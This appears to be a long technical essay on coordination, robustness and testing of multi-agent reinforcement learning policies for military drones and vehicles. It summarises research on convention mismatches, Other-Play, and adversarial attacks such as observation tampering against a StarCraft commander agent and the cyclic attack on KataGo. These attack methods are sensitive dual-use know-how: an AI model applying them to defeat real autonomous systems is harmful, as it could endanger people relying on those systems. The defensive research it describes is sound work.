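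Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each train a pair of vehicles that can complete a crossing only by taking different routes. A's first vehicle learns to go north and its second south, while B's pair learns the reverse. If an army then teams A's first vehicle with B's second, both always go north, and the opposite swap sends both south. These mixed teams fail every time, whereas vehicles choosing routes at random would get across in half their attempts. Testing each supplier's own pair would never reveal this, because each pair succeeds in 100 per cent of its runs.

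A *convention* is an arbitrary choice that works only because the partner has learned to match it, like driving on the left. A realistic task involves many conventions, such as who fires first, who waits at a junction and what a short transmission means. If two suppliers each settle ten separate conventions by chance, with two equally likely options for each, the probability that they agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024. Most mismatches would probably be harmless, and a single mixed trial would expose the one at the fords. The worrying mismatches are those in situations that rarely come up in trials.

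### How teams come to be mixed

The U.S. Air Force is deliberately creating the conditions for mixed teams. In June 2026 it ordered drones from two makers, General Atomics and Anduril, to fly alongside crewed fighters, and set up a pool of six companies to supply the software that flies the missions. In its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, officials describe this as "software sold separately". The service can license software from any of the six over the next six years, update it quickly and move it between types of aircraft.

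A government-owned software architecture allows drones to run software from different companies. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, software from RTX Collins has begun test flights on the General Atomics drone and software from Shield AI on Anduril's. These flights are good evidence that different programs can fly different aircraft, but the announcement does not address whether aircraft running different companies' software work well as a team. Two programs that can read each other's messages through a shared interface may still go after the same target.

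It isn't clear how much this matters for the Air Force's drones. The service has not said how much of the software comes from MARL, and it plans to pick one primary supplier by summer 2027, which would reduce the mixing.

Even a single supplier can produce incompatible agents through software updates. If it retrains a policy from scratch, the conventions the agents learn will depend on chance, so the new version may reverse some of the old ones. The new version will still pass tests in which it works only with copies of itself. If only half the vehicles receive the update before the radio link fails, vehicles running different versions may meet at the same ford. The supplier can lower the risk by starting the new training from the old policy and by testing the two versions together.

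Losses can also disrupt coordination. Suppose a team of three has learned that one vehicle goes north, one goes south and one covers them from the hill. If the enemy destroys the northern vehicle, the survivors need a convention for who takes over its job, and they will have one only if similar losses occurred in training. A replacement from another unit may have learned different conventions. The racing drones that Geles and colleagues trained in groups of four did much worse in groups of eight, although they all used the same policy.

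If their radios work, the vehicles could agree by radio on which ford each will cross. But if they trained only with perfect radios, they won't have learned what to do when the radios fail. They may also have learned to send messages in a code that another supplier's vehicles don't use.

Human teammates took no part in the millions of simulated runs, and their conventions come from doctrine, drills and experience. They can also solve the coordination problem by giving an order. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). An operator who assigns each vehicle a ford removes the need for a convention, at least while the link holds and there is time to decide, which there isn't when two aircraft have a second to choose which way to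 turn.

Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has hired Palladyne AI to get drones, ships and satellites to operate together, because they now work largely in isolation. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Palladyne AI wins U.S. Army contracts to validate SwarmOS autonomy*, Palladyne's chief technology officer calls collaboration between different makers' platforms the hardest problem in autonomous systems and says the company has solved it. The company's U.S. Army contracts are meant to test that claim. Pierron and Lahire found that the coordination of different kinds of aircraft is largely unexplored in published research on air combat.

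### When agents' estimates disagree

Gross and colleagues propose a way to find situations in which a team of agents trained by Q-learning may coordinate badly. Each agent's network estimates $Q_i(o_i, a)$, the expected return if agent $i$ observes $o_i$, takes action $a$ and then keeps choosing the actions it rates highest. Since the whole team receives the same reward, the agents' estimates for the same situation should be roughly equal.

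The test has four steps:

1. Choose a starting situation $s$ and give each agent its own observation of it.
2. Take the estimate for each agent's best action, $Q_i^{\max}(s)$.
3. Add up the differences between all pairs of agents: $D(s) = \sum_{i<j} |Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)|$.
4. If $D(s)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$, there is a *Q-value gap*, and the situation is worth testing.

If one agent's best estimate of the return is 100 and the other's is 20, then $D(s)$, the sum of the gaps between each pair of estimates, is 80. Both agents will receive the same return, so at least one estimate will be far off. A third agent with an estimate of 90 would bring the total to $10 + 80 + 70 = 160$. A gap is only a warning, because agents also observe different things. A vehicle that can see an anti-tank gun has good reason to estimate a lower return than a teammate behind a wood.

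The researchers used 25 trial runs to set a threshold that about one starting situation in ten exceeds. Their method, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), runs a test only when the gap at the start exceeds this threshold. Checking the gap takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

They tried DisQ in four small games:

- In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
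- In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the destination and can only send messages, while the other can only move.
- In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid.
- In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

DisQ can filter starting positions chosen at random or found by a genetic search for low scores. Gross and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its score fell within roughly the worst 5 per cent of scores under random testing. The table gives the percentage of completed runs that failed in some of the games. Some teams shared one network and others had a separate network for each agent.

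| Game and networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

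In the best case, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. Genetic search without DisQ found 2,691, also in 25,000 runs. DisQ is therefore most useful when each run takes a lot of computation, as it would in a detailed military simulator. If runs take little computation, genetic search without DisQ finds more failures in total.

The lower half of the table shows that the method can also fail to help, or make testing less effective. With three agents and a shared network in Simple Spread, random testing with DisQ found failures less often than random testing alone. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the starting positions hardly affect the score, and between 63 and 85 per cent of failures had no gap at any point. For two agents with separate networks in Simple Spread, 22 per cent of failures had a gap at the start and another 59 per cent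 developed one later. Checking throughout the run would catch more of these failures, but the tester would have to run the simulation. The method also depends on good estimates. For one half-trained team, only 2.7 per cent of the runs DisQ selected were failures, about half the rate under random testing.

DisQ can't be applied to every kind of MARL. MAPPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, normally trains a single value network for the whole team, so DisQ has no separate estimates to compare.

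A low score also doesn't prove that poor coordination was the cause. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, agents collided in 48 per cent of the failed runs and 22 per cent of the others, so many failures involved no collision. In another run, both agents predicted a score of about −40, but the team scored −83. This shared error was almost ten times as large as the 4.5-point difference between their predictions.

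DisQ would also miss the mixed pair at the river. A's vehicle and B's vehicle have each always earned 20 points by going north, so both estimate a return of 20. The gap between their estimates is zero, yet they block each other. The method is designed to find weak spots in a team that trained together, so it offers little protection when an army combines agents that trained apart.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

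*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a new partner without practising together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they win 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and always win, but agents from different training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers should therefore choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

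Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. Designers list the *symmetries* of the task, meaning the ways of swapping names that leave the task itself unchanged, and the program applies a random one to each partner in every run. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy with the names swapped. The agent can no longer rely on the partner to break ties in one particular way.

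At the river, the program would swap "north" and "south" for one vehicle in half of the runs. The rule "first north, second south" would then fail half the time and earn 10 points on average. Suppose a bridge downstream has room for both vehicles but takes longer to reach, so using it earns the team 18 points. Ordinary self-play would still use the fords, where it can always get 20. Other-Play would choose the bridge, and two suppliers who both used the method would both send their vehicles there. Without the bridge, or some other difference between the options, Other-Play could do no better than 10.

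Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network and the random starting point, and then paired them.

| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
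|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good if judged only by the agents' scores with their own partners. The self-play agents developed private codes. One agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

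The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent in this trial came from a better-matched group, whose members averaged 20.99 points with one another when only the random starting point differed. So agents can cooperate well with others trained in nearly the same way and still be poor partners for people.

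The method requires designers to know the symmetries and everyone to agree to use it, and both conditions are harder to meet in war than in a card game. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but two real fords always differ in depth, cover and distance. The vehicles can use any such difference to coordinate, but only if both suppliers' simulators represent it.

Suppliers who agree on the method will still write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. They built 22 versions of the program, with different network types and training settings, and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

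This suggests that a defence ministry could get compatible agents by specifying the training method in its contracts, without seeing each supplier's code. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one game, and a single research team made all the versions by changing settings in a common design. Real competing suppliers would also use different simulators and rewards.

Planners can resolve the conflicts they foresee more simply with a written rule. For example, "The vehicle with the lower serial number takes the northern ford" would solve the river problem without any training. But planners can't write rules for conventions they don't know exist, such as the agents' private codes in Hanabi.

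### Why an adversarial teammate learns sabotage

Another way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with the most difficult ones possible. This *adversarial training* works well in games with a winner and a loser, where an adversary searches for the agent's weaknesses, the agent learns to correct them, and both improve. It fails when the adversary is supposed to be a teammate.

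At the river, the adversary would be rewarded for minimizing the first vehicle's score. It could go to the same ford, but only if it can predict the first vehicle's choice, so parking across the approach road is more reliable. No policy can get the first vehicle past a blocked road, so the first vehicle learns nothing. Because teammates share a reward, the adversary is also sabotaging its own mission, which no sensible partner would do.

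*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) solves this by limiting the adversary to rational behaviour, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy a partner might have. Going north is the best response to a partner that goes south, and vice versa. Blocking the road is never the best response to any partner, so the rule excludes it. The first vehicle now faces partners that may go either way. If it can see its partner, it can learn to take the other ford. Otherwise, its safest choice is to pick a ford at random, which earns 10 points on average whatever the partner does.

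Rational Policy Gradient enforces this limit with an extra set of agents called *manipulators*. The adversary trains only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its own behaviour so that the adversary learns habits that clash with those of the agent under test. To do this, the program calculates how a change in the manipulator's policy would alter the adversary's next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

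The clearest results come from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen. An older method trained pairs to score well with their own partner and badly with everyone else, in the hope of producing varied strategies. These cooks scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others. Video showed that they blocked the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve. Cooks trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 both with their own partner and with others.

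Without being given a particular failure to look for, the method also found a weakness in a cook trained by ordinary self-play. This cook scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with one that moved anticlockwise, because it had learned to work with a partner that moved clockwise. The anticlockwise partner could make soup with another cook that moved the same way. This is the same kind of failure as the one at the fords.

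In a game where agents collected matching coins without seeing each other, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 with the most damaging rational partner. An agent trained with one version of the new method scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 with that kind of partner. Another version's agent fell to 0.25, so limiting adversaries to rational play does not make every agent robust. Plain adversarial training produced agents that scored zero.

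There is no proof that the adversaries always end up rational, and the method is slow. The version that trains varied partners takes roughly six times as long as self-play, so a month of training for an air combat policy would become about half a year.

### How far these games are from military tasks

All these results come from games simpler than operations at the lowest tactical level of command. Most have two players, and the only enemies are zombies that move at random. The zombies die and are replaced, but the players do not. The players also have a fixed set of moves, whereas a military team may include aircraft, ground vehicles and people with different capabilities.

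The drops from 24 points to 2.5 in Hanabi and from 240 to 4.6 in Overcooked show that success within a team is almost no evidence of success between teams, but their size can't predict how a mixed formation of drones would do. Larger tasks offer more room for private conventions, so there is little reason to expect the problem to shrink.

A ministry can check for coordination failures by putting different suppliers' agents in the same simulated team without retraining them. Six suppliers with two software versions each would give 66 different pairs, a manageable number, but 1,365 possible teams of four if a team can include copies of the same agent. Varying the mission, the losses or the radio conditions would add more cases.

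## Noise, damage and deliberate attack

Six drones search a valley together, telling one another by radio which parts they have covered. After ten minutes a jammer cuts the link, and ten minutes later the jamming stops. *Robustness* is how well the team searches while the radio is out. *Resilience* is how well it recovers once the radio works again. Here are invented figures for two such teams, in square kilometres searched per minute:

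| | Before the jamming | Ten minutes of jamming | Ten minutes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Team B | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Team A's drones mostly circle when they lose contact, then resume the search as soon as it returns. Team B's drones keep searching, each guessing where the others have been. By the time contact returns, they are scattered in ways that never came up in training, and several go on searching the same ground. Both teams cover 160 square kilometres in the twenty minutes, so an average over the whole period would not show the difference. If the jamming lasted longer than the period of restored contact after it, team B would cover more.

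Li and colleagues complain that MARL researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and define them separately:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim b_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big] \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim b_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

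The disturbance $u$ is drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$. For robustness, the team starts normally and $u$ acts throughout. For resilience, the team starts at time $t_u$ in the state $s_u$ left by the disturbance, and no further disturbance occurs.

Two of the researchers' simulated drone tasks show that a policy can withstand a disturbance without being able to recover from it, and vice versa. In one, two drones flew to separate goals. When small, deliberately misleading errors were added to their observations, they got close to their goals but kept drifting off. Once the errors stopped, they flew normally. In the other task, two drones shared a goal among obstacles. They reached it even with more and larger obstacles than usual, apart from minor collisions. But when the researchers removed the extra obstacles and started the drones close to the goal, where the disturbance had left them, one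 accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could settle. The drones start farther away in the normal version of the task, which may explain why they failed at a flight that should have been easier.

### Faults, false data and exploited weaknesses

A *random fault* is one that nobody planned, such as an overheated motor, dust on a camera or an aerial cut by a shell fragment. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen and train policies to handle them.

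*Tampering* changes what the agents observe. An enemy might fake a position signal or break into the network that carries sensor reports. The agents then receive false data, even though the vehicles are undamaged and the simulator may have been accurate. Authentication and independent sensors can detect some tampering.

An enemy can also exploit a weakness in the policy through ordinary actions such as moving, waiting and shooting, without tampering with the vehicles or their data. Every observation is then true, so encryption does not help, and a monitor that checks for false data will not detect the attack.

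It matters whether a disturbance is deliberate, because random ones rarely expose a policy's weak spots. Suppose a policy blunders badly in one battle out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random battles would miss the blunder about nine times in ten. An enemy who knows what triggers the blunder can try to cause it in every battle.

### Tests of 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues' October 2025 study is the largest on this subject, with 82,620 experiments. Each experiment is one test of a trained team. The study combined 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training and five repeats, which produced about 3,000 separately trained teams. Each team was tested 27 times: once without disturbance, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after it. The work took about 230,000 hours of graphics-card time, or 26 years on a single card.

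The tasks come from four environments: a pair of robot hands, a small group of drones, road traffic and the voltage of an electricity grid. Li and colleagues call these "real-world" because they model real robots or use real data, but all the tests ran in simulators. None of the tasks was military, including a drone task called "swarm versus swarm", in which two groups only have to fly through each other without colliding.

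Twelve of the 13 disturbances corrupt either what agents observe or what they do. The corruption is random, chosen to do the most harm at that moment, or produced by a program trained to do the most harm over time. It affects either every agent mildly or one agent heavily. The remaining disturbance alters the environment, for example with larger obstacles or higher electricity demand. This last category is somewhat inconsistent, because for the drones it includes the points lost in a collision and a setting for how often training reuses old experience, neither of which a drone could encounter in flight.

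The teams that cooperated best in normal conditions were usually also the best at withstanding mild disturbances and recovering from them. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances became more severe. A high score in an undisturbed simulator is therefore reasonable evidence that a team will cope with a mild disturbance such as a dusty camera, but poor evidence that it will cope with heavy jamming.

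Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not predict robustness to another. Teams that coped well with corrupted actions did not tend to cope well with corrupted observations or a changed environment. Coping with mild disturbances to every agent did not predict coping with severe disturbances to one agent.

Li and colleagues argue that each algorithm gives agents practice with particular kinds of disturbance. MADDPG, one of the three algorithms they tested, adds random noise to agents' actions throughout training, so its agents get used to doing something slightly different from what they chose. These agents were the most robust to corrupted actions. Agents trained with MAPPO and a related algorithm, HAPPO, experiment a lot at first, but their choices become nearly fixed by the end of training. They coped worse with corrupted actions but better with corrupted observations. The researchers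 attribute the better handling of corrupted observations to the central network that estimates returns during training.

A similar explanation applies to the difference between errors in one agent and errors in all agents. A one-metre error in every drone's position shifts the formation a little, but a fifty-metre error in one drone's position leaves its teammates dealing with a partner that behaves strangely. Mild noise gives them no practice at that. These explanations fit the results, but the study did not isolate the causes.

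### What better settings gained

Li and colleagues varied 15 training settings, such as the learning rate and network size. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. A procurement contract that specified only the algorithm, such as MAPPO, would therefore leave many of the choices that affect results unspecified.

Several findings go against standard practice:

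- Developers usually keep the final version of a policy. Keeping the saved version with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience improved robustness by 13.62 per cent on average, because robustness went on changing after cooperation had levelled off.
- The network that estimates returns should learn faster than the policy. Most published code gives both the same learning rate.
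- Leaky ReLU, a formula for the network's artificial neurons that never lets them fall completely silent, beat the usual ReLU. Silent neurons can switch on unexpectedly when inputs look unfamiliar.
- GAE and PopArt, two common techniques for steadying the estimates of return, made results worse on average.
- Giving all agents the same network helped when they had similar jobs and hurt when their jobs differed.

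StarCraft may be a poor guide to whether agents in other settings should share a network. In a fight between three marines a side, MAPPO's score fell from 18.6 to 11.6 when each agent had its own network instead of sharing one. In a simulated four-legged robot with four agents, each controlling two joints, separate networks raised the score from about 12,300 to 17,300. A developer who tuned the settings on StarCraft would probably share one network across a force of tanks, drones and scouts, which may well be the wrong choice.

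The best combination of settings for each task improved cooperation by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent, without a new algorithm. When the researchers added the same settings to ERNIE, an existing method for robust training, its results on these measures improved by 89.43, 65.83 and 82.96 per cent respectively.

However, they picked the best combination separately for each task, using the same measures they then reported. The gains therefore show how much better a team can get at handling disturbances its developers anticipated. They are probably too optimistic for a new type of disturbance, particularly because robustness to one of the 13 tested types carried over so poorly to the others.

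### False data for the TigerClaw commander

In an early military study of tampering, Dabholkar and colleagues attacked their own TigerClaw agent, which directs a task force across a dry riverbed in StarCraft II. They assumed an enemy could intercept the agent's observations and alter them slightly before they reached it. They did not change the agent's network, the terrain or the Red force.

Without interference, Blue engaged early and destroyed most of Red in the first 100 steps. With altered observations, the agent repeatedly sent units to parts of the map with no Red troops, and Red destroyed those units. Some units moved back and forth around one spot. Blue's aviation, which the researchers considered crucial to winning, ended with 2 per cent of its health on average, while Red's aviation kept 77 per cent.

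On the Fort Irwin map, the attack had a different effect. Blue normally hunts Red down, but under attack it drifted towards the bottom of the map, away from the fighting. Blue's losses rose only slightly, so a staff that monitored only friendly casualties would have seen little wrong, but Red's losses fell a great deal.

Most of the harm came through the map image. Small changes to the list of 287 numbers, which includes unit health, had little effect by themselves. The effects of the smallest changes varied widely from battle to battle. Larger changes worked more consistently but would be easier to notice.

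Dabholkar and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, with full access to the agent's network, including all its internal numbers, and control of the data feed. Gaining such access to software in a guarded headquarters would require a serious breach. It is easier to imagine for policies that run on board cheap drones, which an enemy can shoot down and examine. However, the researchers chose a quick method of attack over stronger ones to save computing time, which favours the defender.

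They also found, surprisingly, that the agent trained with the older A3C algorithm, which played TigerClaw much worse than the PPO agent, hardly reacted to the attack. To check whether the algorithm was the reason, they trained a PPO agent for only 1 million steps instead of about 40 million, so that it played about as badly as the A3C agent. This PPO agent also resisted the attack.

The weaker agents were probably harder to mislead because they responded little to what they observed. When the researchers tried 10,000 random small changes to an observation, these agents' outputs stayed almost the same. An agent that gives much the same orders whatever appears on the map also commands poorly. The skilled agent performs better because it responds to details, but this also lets false details mislead it. It is not known whether longer training always makes agents fragile in this way, and Dabholkar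 and colleagues left the question for later work.

### Enemies that win by playing badly

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained against one particular agent, whose policy stays fixed during training. The opponent can affect the agent's observations only through its own actions in their shared environment.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated humanoid robots in contests such as one robot trying to run past another. Some of the trained opponents never stood up but lay on the ground in odd positions, and the other robot, which could handle a normal opponent, stumbled and fell. It coped much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, which showed that seeing the opponent was making it fall.

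That result did not show whether stronger agents would have the same problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

The adversary won by drawing KataGo into a particular kind of blunder. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, describes the "cyclic attack" on its project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save them but doesn't take them. Its estimate of its own chance of winning stays high for many moves after the position can no longer be saved. A military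 user who relied on a policy's own estimate of success to detect this kind of failure would have received no warning.

The same attack beat other top Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help. This weakens the defence of keeping a policy secret, because an enemy without a copy of an army's policy could train against a similar one and hope that both share the same weakness. Secrecy still makes an attack harder to develop, since the enemy cannot practise against the policy itself millions of times, as anyone can with KataGo.

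KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then trained new adversaries, one of which won 47 per cent of games against a network from May 2023. Networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had more than twice as much of this defensive training as that one. A new "gift" attack, in which KataGo inexplicably gives away two stones, won 91 per cent of games against the December network when KataGo searched only briefly before each move. Another adversary won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network when KataGo searched for much longer.

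FAR.AI tested two other defences. One trained the program against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. The other used a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, in place of the type of network that all the vulnerable programs shared. The transformer program was still vulnerable to the original attack, and new adversaries beat the program trained against the series. However, *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the new attacks took more computing to find than the first one had.

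In the published version of their study, Tseng and colleagues (2025) explain why Go should have been one of the easier settings for defending a program against attack. An adversary has only a limited number of legal moves each turn. The game is purely competitive, so making a program harder to exploit doesn't weaken its ordinary play. The defenders also began with a known attack that people can recognise and repeat. A commander facing a real enemy has none of these advantages. The newest network tested is from May 2024, so the results don't show how later versions of KataGo would do.

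The results also suggest that a policy can beat expert players and still have weaknesses that a trained adversary could exploit. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the Stratego agent Ataraxos and still lost heavily. That is good evidence of its skill, but people had been playing against superhuman Go programs for years before a trained adversary found the cyclic attack. The Red force that Frazer-Nash trained against a fixed Blue plan is similar to these adversaries. A defence ministry can use the same technique to find weaknesses in its own policies before an enemy does.

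### Training for the worst plausible conditions

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a cooperative team for the worst case within a range of possible environments. The designers set the size of that range by choosing a number, $\rho$, for how far they assume the real environment might differ from the simulator.

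Preparing for the worst case is harder with several agents. If each vehicle at the river prepares for its own worst case, one may plan for mines at the northern ford while another plans for mines at the southern one, and their combined choices suit neither situation. Qu and colleagues have all the agents prepare for the same environment, the one that is worst for the whole team. They prove that the agents' separate choices then together form the best joint action for that case.

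In the simpler of their two versions, the learning target for the team's value becomes

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{next}}]$$

where $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated value of the next situation. The idea is that at each step, with weight $\rho$, things go as badly as possible and the team earns nothing more. The formula is the ordinary one with a lower discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\rho$ is 0.01, a reward 100 steps away counts for 13 per cent of its value instead of 37. If $\rho$ is 0.1, it counts for about 0.001 per cent, and the team has almost no reason to work towards it. Their other version, based on a measure called total variation, shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones and has no such simple equivalent.

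Most of the experiments involve heating and cooling a building. In the hardest test, the policies had to work in a different climate and a different season from those in training. The total-variation version scored higher than ordinary training with all three algorithms the researchers tried:

| Algorithm | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| QMIX | 0.478 | 0.520 |
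| QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.733 |

The gain for QMIX is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. With VDN, an older robust method did about as well, at 0.624. The researchers also tested a StarCraft II skirmish of three units against five, with noise added to the enemy positions the agents observed. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate, but larger ones lowered it again because the agents became too cautious.

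In several cases robust training maintained or even improved performance in the original environment, which is unusual for such methods. The main drawback is having to choose $\rho$. Qu and colleagues chose it for the building by testing policies in two other climates. An army would need similar samples of the conditions it expects to meet, and it may not have any for a new enemy.

The team's true expected return is guaranteed to be at least as high as the robust estimate only if the real environment lies within the chosen range. The theory also assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the complete state of the environment. That may be reasonable for a building full of thermometers, but at the river it would mean that no enemy could hide from all three vehicles at once.

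### Practising with a broken team

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a team to win even when cooperation between its agents is disrupted. In each training battle, the program randomly divides the team into two groups and blocks the information that each group receives about the other. It also replaces some agents' actions with ones that have as little influence as possible on the other group, such as retreating.

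Their main tests are small StarCraft II battles against the game's scripted opponent. The table gives percentage win rates on a map where each side has seven marines, two heavier infantry units and an aircraft that heals them. "Misleading observations" are small harmful changes to what one agent sees. The Wolfpack attack disrupts one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that try to adapt.

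| Training | No disturbance | Misleading observations | Wolfpack attack | Broken interactions | One unit disabled | Two units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.6 | 83.3 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Against misleading observations | 98.0 | 98.0 | 57.9 | 7.3 | 67.3 | 3.1 |
| Against Wolfpack | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 13.5 | 77.1 | 27.1 |
| Against broken interactions | 99.7 | 97.0 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 58.1 |

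Without a disturbance, all four teams win nearly every battle, so ordinary testing could not distinguish between them. The two older defences do very well against the attack they trained on but much worse against broken interactions, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues' method generalises better, although the agents trained against Wolfpack still win more often against that attack.

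The 88.7 per cent comes from the kind of attack the team had practised against, so the columns for disabled units are more informative. They also cover the loss of part of the team, which is common in war. Recordings of the battles show that wounded soldiers learned to walk to the healing aircraft when an attack drove it away, then return to the fight once they had recovered. When a marine was in danger, a healthier one learned to move up and hold the line.

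Even these columns need some caution, because the researchers chose the method's settings partly from results with one unit disabled on two other maps. Training can also make up for only so much. With three marines a side and one disabled, the method raised the win rate from 0 to only 25 per cent. In a version of StarCraft where the units and starting positions vary from battle to battle, teams trained with the method won 33 to 50 per cent of battles under broken interactions, depending on the type of army, compared with 5 to 11 per cent for ordinary QMIX.

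Training took only 18 per cent longer than ordinary QMIX, about 56 hours instead of 47, while several rival methods needed around 100. Designers must decide how much of the team to disrupt, because the agents learn nothing useful if there is too little disruption and fail to learn the task if there is too much.

Both 2026 methods address faults and false data. Neither set of experiments includes an enemy trained to beat the finished team, because the opponents in the StarCraft battles follow a script. KataGo's defences also looked good against the original adversary but failed when researchers trained a new one.

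## What testing and safeguards can establish

Engineers check a learned policy in three ways. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its written specification, for example that two drones never come within 50 metres of each other. *Validation* means checking that the specification suits the job. A drone that flies into power lines can still meet a specification that doesn't mention them. In *operational testing*, ordinary users try the system in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange, with bad weather, failing radios and an opposing force that is trying to win.

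### Why reading the code does not help

For ordinary flight software, engineers write down each requirement and identify the lines of code that implement it. If an aircraft has to climb whenever it is below 300 metres, a reviewer can find the line that compares the altitude with 300, and a tester can run it at altitudes above and below 300 metres. For the most critical civil software, the guidelines call for tests that cover every possible outcome of every decision in the code.

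A learned policy has no line of code that implements a particular requirement. KEEP, a cyber-defence policy that Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audit in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, chooses its actions with a network of 476,167 learned numbers. The code that runs such a network mostly multiplies and adds, and would be the same if the numbers were random. One run executes nearly all of it, so a tester can cover every line and learn almost nothing about how the policy behaves. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) identifies the obstacle to ordinary aerospace certification as the inability to trace requirements to the learned values, which do not usually correspond to physical requirements.

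In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said that no pathway existed to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). In a December 2025 paper on autonomy, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics still listed the assurance of machine-learning components as a gap (AIAA, 2025).

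Some programs can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. In the worst case, the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. Someone also has to write the property as a formula, which is easy for a rule such as "never command more than 9 g", but nobody has a formula for recognising that an enemy's retreat is a trick.

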